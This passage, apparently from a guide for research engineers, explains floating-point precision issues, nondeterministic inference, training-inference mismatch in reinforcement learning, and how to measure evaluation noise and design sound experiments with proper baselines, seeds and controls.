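FP16 can lose gradients in a similar way, because it rounds very small values such as 0.00000001 to zero. Programs prevent this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 65,536. This enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and the program divides the gradients by that factor before the update. If a gradient overflows, the program lowers the factor. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this is awkward on many machines, because they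 must all check for overflow and agree on a factor before each update. BF16 made scaling unnecessary and became the usual format for training language models.

The third failure affects every format. FP32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing, and (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of addition can therefore affect the result, and on a GPU that order often depends on how the GPU splits a long sum among its processors and combines the partial results.

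### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model whose temperature is set to 0 always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a 235-billion-weight Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. A tiny numerical difference can decide a near-tie like this one, and every later token depends on the choice.

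A user's answer from a model server depends on how many other people are using it. The server processes requests in a batch when they arrive together, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, split their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish their work, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

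The researchers rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some optimisation. A research engineer who can't accept the slowdown should expect an evaluation score to move a little between runs, even with the same code, model and seed.

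### How small errors affect reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model typically generates several answers to each prompt, and a program scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above the group's average and lowers it for the others. Most systems generate the answers quickly with an inference engine such as vLLM, then use a separate training program to recompute the probability of every token and calculate the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add and round at different points in the calculation, so their probabilities differ slightly, which is called the training-inference mismatch.

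An error in log-probability that looks harmless for one token can add up over a long answer. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If each one is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum over 1,000 tokens is off by 1, and the sequence's probability is off by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the errors were random in direction, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.03 in the sum, or about 3% in the sequence's probability.

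In practice the errors are biased in one direction, because the engine chooses tokens according to its own probabilities and so too often chooses those whose probability it overestimates. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured an average gap of 0.00065 per token for a small reasoning model whose answers averaged about 5,600 tokens. That adds up to about 3.7 per answer, or a factor of nearly 40.

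A two-token example shows how the gap distorts training. Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, but the engine picks A 60% of the time. Both lead to correct answers, so training should favor neither. Each time the engine picks A, training raises A's score by 0.5 units, and each time it picks B, training lowers A's score by 0.5. Over 100 choices, A's score gains 30 units and loses 20, so A becomes more probable even though it is no better than B. If both tokens lead to wrong answers, the signs reverse and training makes A less probable.

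*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the error pulls the training program's probabilities towards the inference engine's where answers tend to succeed and pushes the two apart where answers tend to fail. Comparing each answer with its group's average doesn't fix this, because nearly every continuation fails after an early mistake.

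The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each token by the training program's probability divided by the engine's. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B gets 0.5/0.4, so A gains 25 and loses 25. But if the engine gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the training program gives it 0.01, the weight is 100, and that token can dominate the update. Most programs therefore cap the weight, often at 2 or 3, which lets some of the error return.

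Extreme weights are most common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses, which may change the output a lot. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the models tested, rounding accounted for the many small disagreements between the two programs, but differing choices of expert made the rare large ones much larger.

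### Whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run

To find out, researchers need an engine that agrees exactly with the training program. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) built one by using the same model code and kernels for both. They trained a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model twice, changing only the engine. With the ordinary engine, the reward on the training problems rose to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255. With the exact engine, it reached 0.753 and was still improving. A smaller model gave the same result with three different seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

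Thinking Machines found the same with an 8-billion-weight model, which collapsed partway through training with the ordinary engine but not with an exact one. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a more extreme case from the AI company Fireworks, in which the average gap for GLM-5.2 was around 0.013 per token. The training program used clipping, which ignores a token when its probability appears to have changed too much since the engine wrote it. The mismatch between the two programs looked like such a change, so clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the two programs agreed exactly, clipping discarded no tokens and the run stayed stable.

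The warning signs can be misleading. In one of the smaller runs by Zhong and colleagues, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while a standard measure of drift stayed nearly flat. That measure compared the training program's new probabilities with its old ones, so it couldn't show a disagreement with the engine. An engineer also has to record the engine's probabilities and compare them directly with the training program's.

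### Format, placement or correction

These experiments show that the mismatch can ruin training. Researchers disagree about what causes it, and therefore about what an engineer should change.

Qi and colleagues blame the BF16 format, arguing that it has so few fraction bits that every small difference between the two programs becomes a visible rounding error. FP16's steps are eight times finer. When they switched both programs to FP16, the mismatch over whole answers became about 24 times smaller. They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so with a sound training method it should learn to solve nearly all of them.

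With BF16 and GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares groups of answers, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Token-by-token importance sampling delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With a correction that weighted or rejected whole answers, training stayed stable and accuracy reached 95%, though learning was slow. With FP16, a plain algorithm reached 99%. FP16 also helped with larger models, a mixture-of-experts model, and a model from another family. Before training, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so the gain wasn't simply due to FP16 making the model more accurate from the start.

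Qi and colleagues' claim that BF16 is the root cause is less certain. The exact engines built by Zhong and colleagues and by Thinking Machines removed the instability by making the two programs agree, without switching to FP16. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder case. The NVIDIA team wanted to generate answers in FP8, which is much coarser than BF16, because generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. FP8 made generation up to 44% faster with an 8-billion-weight model.

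With capped importance sampling, that model learned about as well as it did with BF16, but it learned noticeably worse without it. The same correction wasn't enough for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. When the engine used FP8 and the training program used BF16, the gap between them rose sharply around step 700 and the run crashed. When both used FP8, the run closely followed one that used BF16 throughout. Lowering the training program's precision therefore made training more stable, which suggests that the main problem is disagreement between the engine and the training program rather than coarse rounding.

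Ke and colleagues looked for the places where the two programs produce different results. Even when both use BF16, one program may round a value after each operation, while another combines several operations and rounds only at the end. Take 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 in BF16. Rounding after each addition gives 1, but keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding once at the end gives 1.0078. A mismatch of this kind also contributed to one of the faults in Anthropic's service in 2025.

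Compiling a model changes where its values are rounded. Ke and colleagues tested all four combinations of compilation on or off in the engine and the training program. Training was stable when the two settings matched and collapsed when they differed. When compilation was off in the training program, turning it off in the engine too was enough to keep training stable, without increasing the training program's precision.

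Next they changed where the training program rounded, without changing the engine. The most important place was the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. Keeping its intermediate values in FP32, as the engine did, prevented collapse in all four models they tried and made the training calculations only 1% to 2% slower. Without this change, adding precision in another part of the network slightly increased the mismatch in two of the three models they measured, presumably because errors that had cancelled each other out no longer did.

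The successful change reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22%, which is puzzling. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places damage the updates more than errors in others, but they didn't test this directly. All four models belong to the Qwen family, and all the training data were mathematics problems. An engineer working on another kind of model would have to find the relevant rounding points for that model.

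A third view is that the two programs will always differ a little, and that training collapses when nothing corrects for the difference. Thinking Machines stabilized its collapsing run with importance sampling alone. Zhong and colleagues found that capping the weights of individual tokens and rejecting the worst answers came close to matching the exact engine. However, they could compare against that engine while choosing the settings, which most teams can't do.

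The right correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. Li and colleagues separated rounding errors from stale weights, which arise when the engine keeps using old weights as training proceeds. They trained a 0.6-billion-weight model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles, testing both importance sampling and score centring. Score centring calculates the average push that the engine's choices would produce regardless of merit (the extra 10 units per 100 choices in the two-token example) and subtracts it. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles. The model started at 8.2%, and a run with almost no mismatch reached 46.5%.

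| Correction | Engine in FP8 | Engine with stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring did best against rounding errors but poorly against stale weights. The runs were short and the model was tiny, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal. The FP8 results also qualify the calculation about long answers, because a large error in a sequence's probability is dangerous only if it changes the updates. Rounding put the log-probability of long answers off by a total of 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000 in probability, yet the corrected runs learned well.

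Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give a different explanation for the instability. Their 4-billion-weight model collapsed after about 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and the mismatch grew during the collapse. Cutting the rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, so they concluded that it depends on how training moves the weights and isn't just fixed background noise. Because a low rate from the start wastes time, they looked for a warning sign, and found that the length of the answers roughly tripled within a few steps around step 100. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals, starting some time after this jump, kept training stable.

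The results conflict in places. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the precision didn't prevent collapse, while Qi and colleagues found that it nearly always prevented it. The only correction that worked for Zhang's group, token-by-token importance sampling, failed for Qi's. The two groups used different models and data, and nobody has compared all the remedies in one setting.

Disagreement between the two programs is the best-supported cause, because making them agree stabilised training in every experiment that tried it, at high precision or low. FP16 helps because it shrinks the disagreement, corrections compensate for it, and a lower learning rate probably gives it less chance to grow. Still, FP16 is sensible to try first because it takes a few lines of code and causes no slowdown, although Qi and colleagues warn that very large models may overflow in it. Exact agreement can take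 a lot of work. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes engineers checking every kernel call in the model's forward pass, the calculation of its predictions, to make two programs match bit for bit.

Software engineers are well prepared to audit two implementations by reading them closely and testing them piece by piece, but they are less likely to know that a difference in the fourth decimal place can justify the effort.

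### Diagnosing an unstable run

When the loss jumps or becomes NaN, the cause may be numerical, but it may also be a bug, a strange batch of data or too high a learning rate. An engineer can narrow it down in this order:

1. Check the logs for the size of the gradients and the largest value in each layer. The usual measure of gradient size is the norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Compare the largest values with the format's limit, and note whether they grew steadily or jumped.
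2. Load the last checkpoint before the trouble and replay the same batches with the same random choices. Do this first in the original format, to confirm that the fault returns, and then in FP32.
3. If the FP32 run behaves better, compare the two runs layer by layer, as in the search for silent bugs, and find the first layer that differs by more than normal rounding. If the predictions match and only the gradients differ, start at the last layer, because the program computes gradients from the end of the network backwards.
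4. Change the learning rate only if FP32 doesn't help, or if the logs show values growing over many steps.

The logs are necessary because a replay can mislead. In the one-weight model from the first section, a learning rate of 0.12 makes the loss grow by about 35% at every step. The loss starts at 9 and passes FP16's limit after 30 steps. An engineer who replays only the last step in FP32 will get a finite loss of about 66,000 and may blame FP16, although the learning rate is at fault. The log would show 30 steps of steady growth, as would a longer replay in FP32.

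Qiu and colleagues investigated a real case in much this way. They were training a mixture-of-experts model in FP8 when, after about 500 stable steps, the gradient norm jumped from about 0.3 to 1.75 and accuracy fell. They examined each layer's gradients in the small blocks that share a scaling factor. In the first part of the expert layers, an average of 5% of blocks exceeded the format's range, compared with less than 0.5% in other layers. In the first layer, the figure was 21%. During the collapse, the worst blocks had even more values out of range.

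The run that collapsed used the E4M3 version of FP8, whose largest value is 448, for both predictions and gradients. With E5M2 for the gradients, which allows values up to 57,344, the run stayed stable for its full 600 steps. A lower learning rate might have delayed the collapse, but it wouldn't have shown which numbers were overflowing.

Reinforcement learning allows an even earlier check. Before the first update, the training program and the engine have the same weights, so the ratio of their probabilities should be exactly 1. *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for the verl-omni training library, describes a run in which the ratio averaged 0.99996 because the program had calculated a probability from an FP32 value, then stored that value in BF16 and used the rounded version later. If the ratio starts at 1 and drifts later, Li and colleagues distinguish rounding from stale weights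 by having the training program recompute the probabilities with the engine's weights. Any remaining difference from the engine's probabilities must come from rounding.

Winter's advice to start with a trivially simple task applies here too. When Hugging Face built a new reinforcement-learning trainer, its engineers tested it with a reward for short answers, which any working algorithm should learn within a few steps. The new trainer didn't, even though its default precision was FP32. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to differences in precision that triggered clipping when the model had barely changed. On a difficult task, the engineers might have mistaken the same fault for slow learning.

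Ordinary testing habits can hide small numerical discrepancies. When two results differ in the fifth decimal place, many engineers widen the test's tolerance until it passes, and Thinking Machines warns against this. A test that accepted any ratio within 0.001 of 1 would have passed the ratio of 0.99996.

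## Measurements of noise: designing an experiment that can answer its question

Software engineers learn to treat one passing test as good evidence, but one successful training run is much weaker evidence, even when the code is correct and the arithmetic is stable. Suppose a setting works in one run of three, as Rahtz's did when he repeated it. The chance that three runs all fail is (2/3)³, or 30%, so an engineer who tries up to three times and stops at the first success has a 70% chance of concluding that the setting works. Three successes in three runs would be much better evidence, because a setting that works a third of the time has only a 4% chance of producing them.

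### The error bar on a score

An evaluation asks a limited number of questions, and another equally good set would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 4 points, from 66% to 74%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

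The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for the grouping, the standard error was three times as large. Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

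Research engineers mostly need to compare two models, and the way they do it matters a lot. Suppose A and B answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 125 |

A scores 70% and B scores 67% on the same 500 questions. With only these scores, we combine their standard errors, √(2.05² + 2.10²), to get 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is 3 points plus or minus 5.8. With the individual answers, we can instead score each question +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 15/500, again 3 points. Exactly one of them was right on 65 questions, so the variance is 65/500 − 0.03², or 0.129. The standard error is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points, which narrows the 95% interval to plus or minus 3.1.

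Pairing by question narrows the interval because a set with many easy questions raises both models' scores but leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Pairing helps whenever both models tend to do badly on the same questions, as they usually do, and it only requires keeping the individual answers.

Even so, the interval, −0.1 to 6.1, just includes zero. A is probably better, but the evidence doesn't meet the usual standard. The engineer could have known beforehand that 500 questions might not be enough. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 7.85 × 0.129/0.03², or 1,125 questions, where 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Miller assumed a slightly smaller variance, got 969, and suggested that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

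Randomness in a model's answers adds to the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise, but prediction noise is often the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level without pairing. Pairing lowers the required difference to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

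Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise with less computation. The model may then always answer correctly on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance from data noise. The total variance for a single answer stays the same, but averaging repeated answers to the same question can no longer reduce it.

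Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, a published evaluation used to compare models, from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. An engineer who writes that a model is better at mathematics is making a claim about the wider population.

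### The parts of a sound experiment

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether filtering poor text out of the training data makes a model better at mathematics. A useful first step is to write down a numerical prediction, such as "the filter will raise accuracy on this evaluation by at least 3 points", and what the team will do if the prediction is wrong. The size of the predicted effect determines how many questions and runs the experiment needs. Naming the evaluation in advance prevents the team from trying many evaluations and choosing one that improved. If the filter does nothing and the engineer checks 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

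Leaderboards have the same problem because readers use them to make many comparisons at once. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, re-analyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose the engineer tries ten learning rates with the filter and one without it, and neither the filter nor the learning rate affects the score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will on average be about 2.3 points above the mean, so the useless filter will seem to help. A fair comparison gives both versions the same number of attempts, then repeats the chosen settings with new seeds. A badly chosen setting can distort the comparison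 far more. Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), trained a simulated runner with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that ARENA teaches. The runner scored 2,201 with one network and −1,180 with a larger one, which almost any new method would have beaten.

The engineer should also change one thing at a time. If the filtered run also used a higher learning rate and accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, either change could be responsible. An ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed, would drop the filter and keep the new learning rate. If accuracy stayed at 70%, the filter was probably irrelevant. Sometimes a new component works only with a different learning rate, though, and then it is fairer to tune both versions equally than to give them identical settings.

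Each version also needs several seeds. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly, as if they came from different methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem when further training a language model. The researchers had been comparing training recipes using one run of each. When they repeated one recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. More test questions would have reduced the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

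Three seeds are better than one but are still weak evidence. Suppose the baseline scores 67, 70 and 70, and the new method scores 70, 72 and 74. Every run of the new method scores at least as high as every baseline run, and its average is 3 points higher. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference is plus or minus 4.2 points, so it includes zero. The interval is this wide partly because three runs per method give such a poor estimate of the spread that the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78.

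Few teams can afford to train a large model several times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the spread among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Those checkpoints share a seed, so the estimate could miss differences between runs that are set early in training. An engineer could check it against repeated runs of a small model before relying on it.

The last part is a control that should fail, which means applying the measurement where the thing it is supposed to detect is absent. Software engineers do this when they break a function on purpose to confirm that its test fails. In research, this control is easy to leave out because it takes extra work and, if all goes well, produces a boring result.

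### A control that should have failed

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts a model has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the model's internal numbers as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. One autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so researchers have another language model explain them and score the explanations.

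Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that the features came from learning. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers, with the same average and spread, replaced all the trained weights
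- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model, but with fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

The three models with random weights had learned at most their embeddings. The fifth version was a control that should score no better than chance because its input carried no consistent information about the text.

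In the main experiments, each sparse autoencoder trained on 100 million tokens. It had 64 features for every dimension of the model's activations at that layer, and allowed 32 to be active at a time. Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read passages that activated it and wrote an explanation. The Llama model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

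For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the fifth version stayed near chance. If the fifth version had been the only control, the score would have passed the check. The score did respond to structure in the input, but the random models showed that the structure didn't have to come from training.

Heap and colleagues also found a likely reason. Many features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. Such a feature is easy to explain, for example as "the word 'bank'", and a random network can produce one because it still gives different words different internal numbers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A simple measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens showed this difference, but the explanation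 score did not.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised a different part. It kept the real model's activations but fixed either the directions of the autoencoder's features or their patterns of activity at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour by editing features.

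Neither result shows that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this, only that a high average score is insufficient evidence. They tested one family of models on one collection of text, with one model writing the explanations. The gap between trained and random versions was also wider for the smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer models had found a clear difference. A safety team that wants to report what a model has learned should therefore run the random version of its own model.

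### Implementations that share a name

Different libraries' versions of the same algorithm can perform very differently, but researchers often take their baseline from a library and assume that any version will do. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 23 papers that relied on this assumption and then tested it. They trained agents with five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari video games, using matched settings and five agents per game. Half of the agents beat a professional human tester with three of the implementations, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two. A researcher who chose one of the weak versions as a baseline could report a large improvement for a method no better than ordinary PPO.

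The three good implementations still differed significantly on nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 comparisons at the 5% level, and by the figures Hundal and colleagues give, only four of the nine would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Those four are hard to attribute to chance; in Atlantis, for example, one implementation averaged about 2.1 million points and the others about 0.9 million.

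Hundal and colleagues read the source code to find out why. Two of the implementations ended each game after 108,000 frames, while the third used a library that allowed longer games by default. With the limits matched, the third implementation's Atlantis score fell to about 0.85 million, and the differences on three of the nine games were no longer significant. The programs also limited and averaged gradients differently, but neither discrepancy mattered. The differences on the remaining six games have no known cause.

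They also used a different implementation to repeat a study that had recommended settings for another algorithm. Two of the three recommended settings no longer beat all their alternatives. Their experiment used one simulated robot and five runs per setting, so some real advantages may have been too small to detect. Still, it shows that a recommended setting may not help much in a different implementation.

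This work uses differential testing, which means checking a program against a trusted implementation, and many software engineers already know how to do that. The only new step is to compare the spread of results over repeated runs, because two programs that use randomness will rarely give identical outputs even if both are correct.

### Noise in tests of agents

Coding agents work through dozens of steps, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models at two temperatures with two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents fix real reported faults in software. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

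Temperature 0 didn't help, partly for the numerical reasons that Thinking Machines described. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

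Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent a fair test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The columns give the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they measured.

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
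| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. The table understates the uncertainty for most purposes because every run used the same 500 tasks. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on others.

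The machines that run the test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

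The rise had two causes. Up to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell to 2.1% but the score barely changed, because most of the stopped attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory now let the agent solve tasks in ways that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries and ran out of memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less. Tight and generous limits therefore tested somewhat different abilities. SWE-bench was less sensitive, and its scores rose by 1.54 points when the agents had five times the memory. Anthropic advises doubting leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

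Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses for the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. One scored about 20 points higher under the standard limits, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. The slower harness could solve the tasks but ran out of time. The original gap might matter to someone choosing a tool for impatient users, but it would mislead someone studying what the model can do.

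Some of the tasks were also faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, although people had reviewed them thoroughly before release. One task rejected any solution that changed a database file by even a single byte, a rule missing from the instructions. Twelve had problems because software packages or websites they relied on had changed since release. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. So a ranking can be fairly reliable even when the individual scores, and the gaps between neighbouring agents, are not.

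### Engineering habits that help and habits that mislead

Version control is as useful for evaluations as for code. Terminal-Bench adopted three-part version numbers, which most software engineers will recognise as semantic versioning, in release 4.0, which also raised every time limit to eight hours. A change in the first number means that the tasks or resources have changed and everyone must rerun their agents. A change in the second means that only the grading has changed, so teams can regrade saved work. A change in the third leaves old scores valid. An experiment's record should also include the harness, memory and time limits, since any of these can move a score by more than the improvement under study.

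Engineers who have run A/B tests on websites know how to choose a sample size in advance and compare two versions under the same conditions. They may also have run an A/A test, which compares a version with itself to check the equipment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an equivalent null test for language models, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The method it builds on also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that the test ought to detect. Habits from web testing can, however, lead engineers to overcount independent observations. Each of a website's million visitors may count as one, but an experiment with three training runs has only three, however many questions each model answers.

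Monitoring helps when it separates reasons for failure. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on the repaired benchmark had run out of time, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Dashboards can also make a lead look more certain than it is. In an example from Wang, two versions of a model start from the same checkpoint, and one stays ahead throughout training. Every point on both curves comes from the same 500 tasks, so the curves can't show whether those tasks happened to favour the leader. A paired analysis put the lead at only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, so in this case the lead was real.

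Many teams rerun an unreliable test until it passes, then merge the code. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. An engineer who retries failures and records the successes would report something close to 52.9% as the agent's ability.

Fixing the random seed is another good habit that can mislead. It makes a run easier to repeat, which helps an engineer check that refactored code still behaves as before. But if a new method beats the baseline by chance with seed 42, rerunning both with the same seed will mostly reproduce that result.

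## Evidence on judging which experiments are worth running

An experiment with a fair baseline, enough seeds and a proper control can still be a waste of time if nobody needs the answer. Research taste is the ability to recognize such experiments before running them. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it narrowly, as the ability to choose good problems. MATS also includes smaller choices, such as which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test and how to measure progress. The wider definition suits research engineers better, because many of them work on a question somebody else chose but still decide which experiment to run first and when to give up on an approach.

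On a product team, other people usually set the priorities, though engineers may disagree with them. Users report faults, managers rank features, and customers leave if the wrong things get built. In research, often nobody has asked for the result. Jay worked well from Bloom's list of tasks but gave up within days on a project without one. This lack of outside priorities may be why employers told MATS that taste is so hard to develop.

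### Which step to do first

An engineer can partly calculate the best order of work. Suppose a project needs two steps and fails if either one fails. Building a dataset takes 10 days and works 90% of the time. Checking on public data that a new training method learns anything takes 2 days and works 40% of the time. The second step is necessary only if the first succeeds, so the average time is:

dataset first: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days

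method first: 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 days

The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, in either order. Testing the method first saves work only when the method fails, which happens six times in ten, because the engineer then never builds the dataset.

For any two such steps, it is better to start with the one that has the higher chance of failure per day. Here the method has 0.6/2, or 0.3, and the dataset has 0.1/10, or 0.01. The probabilities are guesses, but the dataset should come first only if the method's chance of failure is below 2%, far from the 60% assumed here.

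The rule assumes that a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step. If an easy step takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and works 40% of the time, doing the easy one first takes 246 minutes on average, against 252 for the reverse. If a failure can become apparent at any point during a step, doing the hard one first is slightly better. Nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough for such small differences to matter, so the calculation is mainly useful when one order is far better than the other.

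One machine-learning researcher used to start projects with the safe, familiar part, which is tempting because it produces visible progress. The researcher often then reached the hard part, found that it couldn't work, and had to throw away the rest. After changing this and other habits, the researcher went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project about every four months. We can't tell from a single before-and-after account how much of the improvement came from changing the order of the work.

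Shrinking a risky step can save even more time than moving it. Before spending 10 days on a dataset, an engineer can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. An engineer can also replace one component's output with correct answers to see how much a perfect version would help. Suppose a system finds relevant documents and then answers questions from them. If giving it the right documents raises its accuracy only from 60% to 62%, a better search component isn't worth building. Software engineers who write throwaway prototypes to test risky designs already have this habit.

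### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation can't show whether success would be worth six days of work. That depends largely on whether the result would change anyone's decision.

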